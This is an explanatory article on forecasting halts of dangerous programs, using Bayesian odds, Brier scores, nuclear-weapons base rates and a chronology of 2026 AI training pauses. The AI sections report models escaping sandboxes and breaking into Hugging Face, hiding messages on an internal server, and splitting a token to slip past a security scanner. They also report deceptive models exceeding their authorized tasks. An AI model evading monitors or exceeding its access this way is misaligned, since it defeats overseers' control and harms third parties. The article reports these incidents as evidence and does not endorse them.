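# Forecasting whether an AI developer or a state will halt a dangerous program, from insider accounts, leaks and other weak evidence

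## What does it mean to forecast that a dangerous program will halt?

Forecasting a halt means estimating the probability that a company or a state will stop, or has already stopped, an effort that others consider dangerous. Intelligence agencies make such judgments about weapons programs, and since at least 2023 members of public forecasting sites have made them about AI companies. The evidence is usually thin. Suppose an employee leaves an AI company and privately tells an outside observer that the leaders of the company's largest project are having doubts. Nobody else confirms this, and the company declines to comment. The observer must then judge how much to raise the probability that the project will stop.

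The observer can easily confuse whether the project will stop by some date, say the end of next year, with whether it has already stopped without an announcement. The former employee's remark about the leaders' doubts is mostly evidence about the first question. Leaders who have doubts may halt the project later, but if they had already done so, someone who worked there until last week would probably have mentioned it, unless the work was in a part of the company she could not see.

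The two answers can be combined. An observer who puts 5% on a secret stop having already happened, and 10% on a stop by the end of next year if the project is still running, should put 5% + (95% × 10%), or 14.5%, on a stop by then. Company statements about the future are an unreliable guide to the 10%. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had said that it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. It later paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions, Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

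### Halt, pause and slowdown

A program is an organized effort by a company or state to build a capability that others consider dangerous. A halt is the end of the dangerous part of a program, with no date for resuming it. A pause is a stop that the actor intends to be temporary or that ends when a stated condition is met. A slowdown is continued work at a lower pace or on a smaller scale.

Real announcements mix these. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a slowdown in scaling up its models, but no halt. As part of the slowdown, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still "on hold" until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended.

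A month later the company stopped again. According to Business Day's *Agents acting beyond orders prompts OpenAI to pause models* (2026), it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again. The stop counts as a pause because the company set a condition for resuming, though no date. The harder such a condition is to meet, the closer the pause comes to a halt, and a condition that nobody could meet would make it one. This pause lasted 11 days, by the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

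Some writers define "halt" differently. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) uses the word for a coordinated stop by governments and recommends making it reversible once safety is assured, which is closer to a long pause.

### Which part of the program?

"Has it stopped?" also has no single answer until someone says what "it" is. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* covers three stops at OpenAI in little more than a week of September 2026:

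- On 20 September a research model in training got around its isolation from the internet, and the company stopped that one run within about three hours.
- It then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models.
- By 28 September it had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the incident. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, put this down to tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond its authorized tasks.

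A forecast that OpenAI would stop a training run came true within hours, and a forecast that it would withhold a product came true for separate reasons. Nothing in the episode would have fulfilled a forecast that OpenAI would give up training AI models. Headlines blur these differences. The title of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests that all training stopped, but the article reports that smaller-scale training, other research and work on products for customers continued that August.

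OpenAI's own figures show how much the choice can matter. On 7 August 2026 the company tightened the rules for work with its Astra models, after preliminary evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the computing power given to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose share rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. An insider on the Astra work could truthfully have said that the company had cut it by more than half, while an outsider watching total computing power would have noticed almost no change.

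It therefore matters which part of the program is dangerous. Barnett and colleagues separate restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running a model that already exists) and on post-training (further adjustment of a trained model). They point out that limits on training lose much of their relevance if the dangerous system already exists. A pause in building the next model should give little comfort to an observer who worries about a finished one.

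Similarly, a state can stop designing warheads but keep enriching uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. In *Iran* (2007), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence judged that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003. A footnote excluded declared civil enrichment, which Iran had resumed in January 2006, from the "program". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called this definition extremely narrow in its critique, *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*. Much of the dispute was about what "program" meant, which better intelligence would not have settled.

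### What the actor says

Neither a press release announcing a halt nor silence from the program's owner can show on its own whether the program has halted. The owner may announce a real halt, or falsely claim one while the work continues. An owner that says nothing may be continuing the work or may have stopped it in secret.

Delays in disclosure make this worse. OpenAI disclosed its two-week summer pause only after it had ended. In the autumn, it resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, anyone relying on the September announcement could think training was still paused. An announcement is evidence about the day it came out, and it can mislead people later even if no one lied.

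### From a report to a probability

Suppose that before hearing from the departing employee, the observer gave the project a 10% chance of halting by the end of next year. (The number is invented; a real one would start from how often comparable programs have stopped.) The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The prior odds here are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9.

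The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the new evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the program is stopping, divided by its probability if the program is continuing. Suppose a departing employee would talk of doubts at the top in 60% of cases where a halt is coming, and in 20% of cases where it is not. The ratio is 3. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds, called the posterior odds:

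posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose an observer puts the chance of a halt at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A report that is three times as likely to appear if a halt is coming than if one isn't triples those odds to 1 to 3, which raises the chance to 25%. A halt is still the less likely outcome.

The 60% is the probability of the report given a halt. Treating it as the probability of a halt given the report is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. *Bayes' rule*, a statistics lesson from the University of Dundee, warns against it.

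The 20% deserves the most attention, because ambitious projects routinely have doubters and the people who leave are not a random sample of the staff. If half of all continuing projects would also produce such a remark, the ratio drops to 60/50, or 1.2, and the forecast moves from 10% to just under 12%. The remark would then be a weak signal, meaning evidence that is only slightly more likely, or slightly less likely, if the program is stopping than if it is continuing.

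| Likelihood ratio | Forecast if the prior was 10% | Forecast if the prior was 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| 1.2 | 11.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 53% | 9.2% |
| 30 | 77% | 23% |

The right-hand column is easy to forget when a report is dramatic. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 15,000. Certain eye problems are ten times as common in people who have the disease, but a patient with those problems has only about one chance in 1,500 of having it.

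People tend to overreact to weak signals. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks, one richer in spades and the other in diamonds, and asked how likely each deck was. Nearly everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction. But when the decks were so similar that the likelihood ratio was below 1.5, participants adjusted too much, and they treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. When the signals were strong, they adjusted too little.

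The same pattern appeared in sports betting and stock index options, where prices moved too much while the outcome was still far off. A forecast about a halt next year, based on rumors, is in much the same position. But the model in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* allows for exceptions when people overlook several features of a situation at once.

### A date, a test and a score

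One outcome cannot show that a 25% forecast of a halt was wrong, because 25% allows for either result. A long run of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of the events they give 25% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained about half the time when the forecast put the chance at 80% or more.

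Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, also proposed what is now called the Brier score. The score for one forecast is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). These scores are then averaged over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A 25% forecast of a halt scores 0.125 if no halt comes and 1.125 if one does. If the observer had ignored the employee and stayed at 10%, the scores would have been 0.02 and 1.62. Listening to her therefore worsens the score by about 0.1 if the project continues and improves it by about 0.5 if it halts.

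The score also sets a minimum standard for skill. In an example of Brier's, it rained on three days out of ten. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19 (lower is better). Forecasts of halts likewise add nothing unless they score better than always forecasting the historical frequency of halts.

A forecast that a program will halt needs a deadline, because without one it can never turn out false. It also needs a test that settles it. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) has both, naming three companies, a reason for pausing and a deadline. A test based on a company's announcement would count false claims and miss secret halts, but if the test is what the company actually did, the answer may stay unknown for years. Strictly, a halt also has no date for resuming, and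 no one can confirm that on the day the program stops. A workable question might be whether a named company will go twelve months without a training run above a stated size.

### Two ways to be wrong

An observer can believe in a halt that has not happened, or miss one that has. The first mistake takes pressure off a program that is still running. Goodman and Bowen (2008) wrote in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* that the 2007 judgment that Iran had halted its weapons work removed, for the foreseeable future, any grounds for military action against its nuclear progress. That was a great gain if the judgment was right, but had it been wrong, the United States would have set aside its strongest threat while weapons work continued. With an AI developer, the same mistake could lead a regulator to stop asking questions, or a safety team elsewhere to think it has more time than it does.

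Missing a halt can also do harm. Governments may impose sanctions or even go to war over a program that no longer exists, and a rival may keep racing against a competitor who has dropped out. An actor who stops and gets no credit for it also has less reason to stay stopped.

Falsely believing in a halt and missing a real one are seldom equally harmful, and the ratio of the two harms determines how sure the observer needs to be before acting. If F is the harm from a false belief and M is the harm from a missed halt, treating the program as stopped makes sense only when the probability that it has stopped exceeds F/(F + M). If a false belief is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%. At a probability of 25%, the observer should relax only if missing a halt would be more than three times as harmful as wrongly believing in one, which is rare when the program could kill people. Easier steps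 have a much lower threshold. Calling a second former employee takes an afternoon, and a 25% chance of a halt is ample reason to do it.

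## How often have states stopped weapons programs?

The observer in the previous section started from an invented figure of 10%. Nuclear history can provide a better one, because historians have dated most of the programs and know how they turned out. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons program, and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. One published summary of the paper puts the number that launched a program at 16, and another puts it at 17.

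It is hard to decide what counts as a program. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons*, which extends Bleek's data to 2023, classifies a country as "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders explore the idea or build up relevant skills without a dedicated program. A country is "pursuing" them if it has an active program to acquire them or to be able to build them at short notice. It is "possessing" them if it has a device it can deliver, so a test explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient.

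Almost all the countries that considered or pursued nuclear weapons without getting them have stopped. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* lists only Iran as recently pursuing them and only Syria as recently considering them. If Iran's is the only launched program still open, about a third of the states that launched one (five of 16, or six of 17) gave up before they had a weapon. Of the 31 states that at least explored the idea, 19 (61%) gave up.

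Forecasting whether a program will stop by a given date, such as the end of next year, requires knowing how long past programs ran as well as how many ended. Libya, for example, stopped only after 34 years.

### The programs that ended

The table counts programs by a looser rule than Bleek's. A program starts when a country's leaders decide to seek a weapon, and it ends when they give up or lose a war. Under this rule, 24 states had programs, and 12 of them stopped before they had a bomb (Yugoslavia did so twice).

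| State | Start | End | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1941 | 1945 | 4 | Defeat in war |
| Japan | 1941 | 1945 | 4 | Defeat in war |
| Australia | 1945 | 1972 | 27 | Reactor delayed, nuclear agency cut back |
| Switzerland | 1946 | 1969 | 23 | Finance officials held back money |
| Yugoslavia (first) | 1947 | 1961 | 14 | Tito turned to civilian work |
| Sweden | 1952 | 1968 | 16 | Government gave up the option |
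| Taiwan | 1967 | 1988 | 21 | US pressure |
| Libya | 1969 | 2003 | 34 | Deal with the US and Britain |
| Iraq | 1971 | 1991 | 20 | Defeat in war |
| South Korea | 1971 | 1978 | 7 | US pressure |
| Yugoslavia (second) | 1974 | 1987 | 13 | Nuclear moratorium after Chernobyl |
| Argentina | 1976 | 1990 | 14 | Elected governments wound it down |
| Brazil | 1979 | 1990 | 11 | President shut it down |

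Of the other 12 states, 10 acquired nuclear weapons. One of them, South Africa, started its program in 1974 and decided in 1989 to dismantle its weapons. The programs of Iran (from 1974) and Syria (from 1979) were still open in 2014, the last year these dates cover.

Many of the dates are uncertain. Switzerland's program has no clear end date because the military work took years to wind down after 1969. Some historians put the South African decision in 1978, and estimates for the start of North Korea's program range from 1968 to 1982. Another widely used dataset differs from this list on 11 of the 24 start dates and omits Australia, Switzerland, Libya and Syria.

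### From dates to a yearly chance

The hazard rate is the chance that a program still running stops within the next year. The estimate is the number of halts divided by the number of program-years, which is the sum of the years each program ran.

The 13 programs in the table ran for 208 years in total. Iran and Syria add 75 more up to 2014. Those years count because a program could have stopped in them and didn't. The ten successful states add about 114 years between their decision to start and their first bomb (dated by the first test for most of them, and by the usual estimates for Israel, Pakistan and South Africa). The total is about 397 program-years.

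h = 13 / 397 = 3.3% a year

A program survives a year with probability 1 − h and survives T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance that it halts within T years is whatever is left:

1 − (1 − h)^T = 1 − 0.967^5 = 15% over five years

Thirteen halts is a small sample, and chance could easily have produced nine or 18. If halts occur at random at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number would run from about 7 to about 22. The hazard rate could then be between 1.7% and 5.6% a year, and the chance of a halt within five years between 8% and 25%.

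Even that range is too narrow, because the halts were not independent. Yugoslavia, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil all stopped between 1987 and 1990, and South Africa decided to stop in the same few years. The end of the Cold War and the spread of elected governments probably influenced several of these decisions, so the 13 halts provide less information than 13 unrelated ones would.

The formula also ignores the chance that a program ends by succeeding. Ten programs built a bomb in the same 397 years. Accounting for this lowers the five-year chance of a halt only slightly, to just under 15%, because most programs were slow. The correction would be much larger for a program a few months from its goal.

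### How the choice of cases moves the figure

Each row of the next table answers a slightly different question with the same history.

| What counts | Stops | Program-years | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts before a first bomb | 13 | 397 | 3.3% | 15% |
| Same, without defeats in war | 10 | 397 | 2.5% | 12% |
| Iran counted as stopping in 1979 and 2003 | 15 | 383 | 3.9% | 18% |
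| States that only explored the idea added | 20 | 432 | 4.6% | 21% |
| Slowdowns and temporary stops added | 24 | 397 | 6.0% | 27% |
| Finished arsenals added | 14 | 829 | 1.7% | 8% |
| Finished arsenals alone | 1 | 432 | 0.2% | 1% |

The row for explorers is based on a guess that the 24 states here are all among Bleek's 31, and that the other seven each explored nuclear weapons for five years and then stopped. Including explorers makes stopping look more common, because cheap early efforts are easy to give up, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An observer worried about a large, well-funded program should leave them out.

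Counting slowdowns has a similar effect. There are 11 such episodes before a first bomb, and including them nearly doubles the annual rate. Sweden, for example, moved its military researchers toward defensive work in 1958 and cut them back sharply in 1966, two years before the final decision. Argentina cut its nuclear agency's budget by 40% after the 1983 election but did not end the weapons program until 1990. Slowdowns and stops are in different rows of the table, so the rate for stops does not apply to a report that a program has been "scaled back."

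States have given up finished nuclear arsenals much less often than unfinished programs. In roughly 432 combined years of states possessing nuclear weapons, only South Africa gave up a bomb it had built. One case is consistent with almost any rate below about 1.3% a year, but the difference from unfinished programs is too large to be luck.

Even the rate at which states give up arsenals depends on how possession is defined. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in the early 1990s. Our World in Data does not count them as possessors, on the grounds that they never had operational control. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* argues that all three could by all accounts have broken the launch codes eventually, and that Belarus and Ukraine held tactical weapons that needed no codes. Counting the three states raises the annual rate from 0.2% to 0.9%.

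### Being able to restart

The calculation so far treats every program as equally likely to stop. *(Nuclear) Change of Plans* (Mattiacci and Jones, 2016) drops that assumption. It uses a multistate model, a statistical model that treats a country as moving between stages (no program, pursuit, possession, reversal) and estimates separately what makes each move more or less likely. In this model, the same factor can make a country more likely to enter a stage and more likely to leave it.

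A state has nuclear latency when it has the technology and skills to build a bomb but hasn't built one. Latency makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire weapons, but also more likely to reverse course. Mattiacci and Jones argue that latent states reverse more readily because they could easily restart, so they give up less by stopping.

The same logic suggests that halts by capable states are less likely to last, and several haven't. Yugoslavia restarted its program after 13 years. Iran's revolution nearly ended its program in 1979, but the new government revived it in 1982. North Korea froze its program in 1994 and revived it around the end of 2002. Taiwan dismantled most of its reprocessing facilities (which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel) in 1977 and secretly began building a new one ten years later. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group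 in Washington, show that the US embassy had already concluded in 1978 that Taiwan was keeping the weapons option open.

In the model, the nonproliferation regime (the treaties and inspections built around the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty) also discourages states from starting a weapons program, but states that already have one are less likely to reverse course under the regime.

One plausible reason is selection. Suppose ten governments want a bomb. Five are half-hearted, with an 8% chance of quitting in any year, and five are determined, with a 2% chance. If all ten start, the average chance of quitting is 5% a year. If a treaty keeps the half-hearted five from starting, the average falls to 2%, even though each government's own chance is unchanged. A base rate from the years before a treaty would then be too high for programs that start after it.

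The raw dates do not show this effect. Of the nine listed programs that began after 1970, five stopped without a bomb and two succeeded. Of the earlier programs, eight stopped without a bomb and eight succeeded. But the countries that started later were also weaker, and many depended on foreign suppliers. A simple count cannot separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the treaty.

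### Programs that nobody saw, and programs that never existed

A base rate can only include recorded programs, and those that quietly stopped are more likely to be missing from the record than those that succeeded. A state that builds a weapon usually tests it, which other countries notice, while a secret design effort abandoned after five years leaves a few files in an archive. These omissions make halts look too rare. If historians have missed four programs that each ran for five years before stopping, the five-year halt rate rises from 15% to 19%.

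An undetected halt also lowers the measured rate of stopping, because the program is still counted as running each year until the halt is discovered. Iraq, the best-known case, had ended its nuclear, chemical and biological programs about a decade before the 2003 invasion, but a list compiled from official suspicions in 2002 would have counted them as still running.

Counts of weapons programs can also include suspected programs that never existed. In *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Poor Toulabi (2021) compiled a new dataset of chemical and biological weapons programs from 1946 to 2010, partly because he thought suspicion had inflated earlier counts. He calls Horowitz and Narang's dataset a case study in threat inflation. Libya shows how the error arises. It was long suspected of having a biological program, but after it announced in 2003 that it would dismantle its chemical and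 nuclear programs, British and American experts went to look and found that the biological program had never existed.

Counting suspected programs that never existed can make the annual rate of halts look lower or higher than it is for real programs, depending on whether anyone resolves the suspicions. Suppose ten real programs had four halts in 100 program-years, a rate of 4%. Adding five nonexistent programs, each suspected for 20 years, brings the total to 200 program-years. If nobody ever resolves the suspicions, the rate falls to 4 in 200, or 2%. If inspectors visit all five, find nothing, and the compiler records five "halts", the rate rises to 9 in 200, or 4.5%.

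Lists of nuclear programs are probably more reliable than lists of chemical ones, because enriching uranium or making plutonium takes large installations, while a chemical weapons plant can look much like a pesticide factory. But nuclear lists can still contain errors. In the 1950s, US intelligence wrongly judged, at least twice for each country, that Belgium, Canada, Italy and several others intended to build the bomb.

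Poor Toulabi notes that the number of states possessing chemical or biological weapons fell after the Cold War to its lowest since the First World War, and he calls the Chemical Weapons Convention an important driver. The treaty took effect in 1997, and within ten years nearly every country had joined. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it allows no member to keep the weapons it covers. The nuclear rate is therefore a weaker guide for a forecaster who expects a similar treaty for another technology.

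### What made them stop, and how to use it

A forecaster who can see the cause of a halt in advance can do better than relying on the average rate. The clearest cause in the documents is pressure from a patron. The Wilson Center's *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* includes the US ambassador's advice in 1975 to be "direct, early, and firm" with Seoul. That September, South Korea's acting foreign minister rejected the American demand to cancel a reprocessing plant. The weapons program was over three years later, so the refusal did not mean that it would continue. The pressure on Taiwan was more covert. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA smuggled out a key figure in the program, which forced Taiwan to move its research away from weapons.

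South Korea and Taiwan both relied on the United States for their defense, which few targets of pressure do. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), an MIT doctoral thesis, found that sanctions imposed for nuclear work have mostly failed. Threats of sanctions worked better. They deterred states that depended on the United States from starting programs, and could stop an existing program if such a state had underestimated the risk of sanctions. The two findings are consistent because governments that fear sanctions give way before they are imposed, so those that end up under sanctions had already decided to endure them.

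Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, compared the policies that weapons-seeking states faced between 1945 and 2012. She found that lasting commitments to cooperate did most to encourage states to roll back their programs, while coercion carried the greatest risk of speeding them up. Iraq, for example, redoubled its efforts after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. But she counts even small steps away from a weapon as rollback, so her findings are better evidence about slowdowns than about halts. *Theory of Nuclear Reversal*, a chapter on how outsiders can induce a state to give up a young program, gives coercion a larger role. It argues that rewards and punishments need the threat of military force behind them.

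Security guarantees also matter, at least before a program is far along. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics on many countries with a study of South Korea and concluded that a guarantee makes the recipient significantly less inclined to seek the bomb. Because restraint depends partly on such guarantees, there is one reason to doubt that the record will hold. In June 2026 CNAS, a Washington think tank, listed American commitments to allies among the main barriers to proliferation, along with treaties and sanctions, and saw new reasons to question whether past success would last.

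New leaders seem to make a change of course more likely, in either direction. Argentina's elected government reined in the program that the generals had run, and South Africa disarmed while dismantling apartheid. But de Gaulle continued the bomb program after returning to power in France in 1958, and General Zia expanded uranium enrichment after taking power in Pakistan in 1977. The effect of a new leader is especially easy to misread when looking only at programs that stopped, because any common event will then look like a cause.

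A forecaster can treat such an event like any other evidence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a change of leaders occurs in 30% of the years when a program halts and in 10% of other years. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a change of leaders this year raises the chance of a halt this year from 3.3% to 9.2%. If the effect lasts only one year, the chance of a halt within five years rises from 15% to about 21%.

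The causes also overlap. South Korea had a patron, a security guarantee and a threat of losing both, but all three were part of its relationship with Washington. Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each would give a combined ratio that is far too high.

### Which of these cases resemble AI?

Nuclear weapons and AI programs both involve rivalry between states, secrecy and the fear of coming second, but an AI developer may have more to lose by stopping. A bomb program costs money every year and earns none, whereas an AI model may bring in billions while its developer is deciding whether to stop. A state that gives up an unfinished bomb also loses nothing it was already using.

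*A theory of nuclear disarmament* offers a test of how much we can learn from a case of nuclear disarmament. In a "hard case", a state dismantles its whole arsenal despite an active weapons industry with people who have a stake in it, and despite a public culture that favors keeping the bomb. South Africa dismantled its whole arsenal and met much of the condition about industry. It did not meet the condition about public culture, because the government did not admit to having the weapons until they were gone, so no politician had to persuade the public to give them up.

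By that standard, a leading AI company looks like a very hard case. It has investors, suppliers, staff with shares, and public claims about the good its products will do. These are reasons to use the rate for finished arsenals, about 1% over five years. But a company could stop building the next model and keep selling the last one. South Africa did something like this in 1985, when it limited itself to seven weapons and ended its work on plutonium devices, four years before it gave up the bomb. The people involved would have to give up much less in a halt of that sort, so the rate for unfinished programs may be the better guide to it.

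Civilian technologies seem closer to AI in some ways, since scientists and companies ran them. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms). The following year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which the work resumed. The pause held partly because the field was small and the delay did little harm. Many countries ban the cloning of human beings, but hardly anyone stood to make money from it. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, after objections that included its cost, noise and pollution.

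These cases show that restraint can happen outside the military. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because there is no agreed list of all the technologies that somebody once thought dangerous, including those that went ahead with little controversy. Without such a list, restraint will seem common or rare depending on whether someone collects examples of restraint or of failed warnings.

A forecaster needs more than one base rate. Excluding defeats in war, states halted programs before a first bomb at a rate of 2.5% a year, or about 5% over two years. For finished arsenals, the figure is less than 0.5%. The 10% prior in the earlier example was therefore high for a true halt. The departing employee's report of doubts among the leadership has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a 10% prior to 25%. It raises a 5% prior to only about 14%, and the arsenal rate to little more than 1%.

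## How often have AI developers stopped or slowed, and did forecasters expect it?

The nuclear record covers about 400 program-years, while the AI record covers a few years at a few companies. The AI record contains pauses and slowdowns, most of them after mid-July 2026, but no halt. The table lists those whose scope and approximate dates are public.

| What stopped | Kind | When | Trigger | What happened next | Made public |
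|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release of a downloadable model | Pause, release only | July 2025 | More safety tests | Came out in August 2025 | At once |
| OpenAI: staff use of a long-running model | Pause | By about June 2026 | Model got around restrictions | Limited use resumed | 20 July, after it ended |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Pause | Two weeks from late July 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | Resumed under stricter rules | 18 August, after it ended |
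| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Pause | On hold by 18 August 2026 | More evidence of alignment wanted | Unclear | 18 August |
| OpenAI: part of the work on Astra | Slowdown | From 7 August 2026 | Possible critical hacking ability | Model came out on 3 September | 7 August |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | Pause | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Research model reached the internet | Resumed | 25 September; its end on 23 October |
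| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release dropped | 28 September 2026 | Deception, exceeding authority | Work on the model went on | 28 September |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next flagship | Pause | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | Higher safety standard, no incident | Not yet due to resume | 30 November |

### Promises and delays before July 2026

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of a model that anyone could download. He wanted more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. According to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, the vice-president in charge of the model also wanted to be sure that the company could be proud of it in every respect. The release had already slipped by a month in June, when Altman mentioned an unexpected research success. The model came out in August, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила две ИИ-модели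 для систем безопасности*, so the second delay lasted only weeks.

Developers had also said in advance when they would stop. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. The framework therefore requires a pause in development at the Critical level only if the safeguards aren't ready, though Fortune later described it as a commitment to pause at that level.

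Anthropic had made a more direct commitment, promising to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company withdrew this promise in February 2026, in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Part of its argument was about what happens when one developer pauses alone. Forecasters in the spring of 2026 therefore had one less written reason to expect a pause from the company with the more cautious reputation.

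By then OpenAI had paused internal use of a model, or was about to, without outsiders knowing. Some of its staff had been trying out the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods. In one test it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and posted them on a public website. In another it split a password-like token in two so that a security scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI stopped internal use, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed this on 20 July, several weeks after access had resumed.

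### The summer pause at OpenAI

On the day of that disclosure, OpenAI traced a much worse incident to its own systems. During cybersecurity tests, its AI agents had escaped their sandboxes and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an earlier, smaller stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software server. The company removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, but did not address the agents' dangerous behavior. The people who approved the restart did not know that the agents had been using the server as a message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. By 8 July the agents were back on the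 internet, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

The response after 20 July was much broader. OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training, then brought it back with heavy restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. The two-week pause on models meant for release happened during this period. OpenAI said that most of the Astra-class training that still ran was for testing the new security measures.

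Work outside the pause continued. Researchers at OpenAI ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Part of that rise comes from a growing supply of computing power, and the number of experiments doesn't measure how much progress the researchers made.

Outsiders also had trouble with the dates. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI would pause some training. By then the two-week pause had already ended, and only the largest run and some other work were still on hold.

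The Hugging Face incident may not have been the only cause of OpenAI's pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Three weeks later it wrote that it had paused reinforcement learning "after the recent Hugging Face incident", acting on a commitment to slow down when risks became unacceptable. Both statements can be true, since the incident could have triggered a pause that the company also had other reasons to want. But anyone using this case to estimate how often incidents lead to pauses has to decide how much of the pause to attribute to the incident.

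The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, and it is unclear whether it ever started. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as resuming reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, but does not mention this run. The August hold could therefore count as a delay, a reduction or a cancellation.

### Astra took 27 more days

The slowdown that OpenAI announced on 7 August, over Astra's possible hacking abilities, had a clearer endpoint because the company still intended to release the model, according to Axios. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* called it possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

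OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. The company presented the launch as a generational leap, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Mint reported that OpenAI announced the same day that Astra had reached the Critical level, which confirmed the finding that had prompted the slowdown. OpenAI released the model anyway because the framework required safeguards and the company judged that it had them.

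The August news was weak evidence that Astra would not appear for a long time, though forecasters could easily have taken it as strong. OpenAI had named a condition that it could meet by its own efforts and would judge for itself, and it was also rewriting the framework that contained the condition.

### The September pause

On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Nine days later OpenAI began a pause alone, because a research model had escaped its sandbox. A forecaster who had raised the probability of a pause because of Altman's talk with staff would have been right partly by luck.

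The same article reports that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. Outsiders can mistake a pause caused by a shortage for caution, and a company has reason to describe it that way.

In the September escape, the model found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up internet addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further red-teaming, meaning attacks on its own system to find weaknesses. This was the first escape OpenAI had reported since the security improvements it announced on 18 August, and Kahn took it as a sign that those improvements were insufficient.

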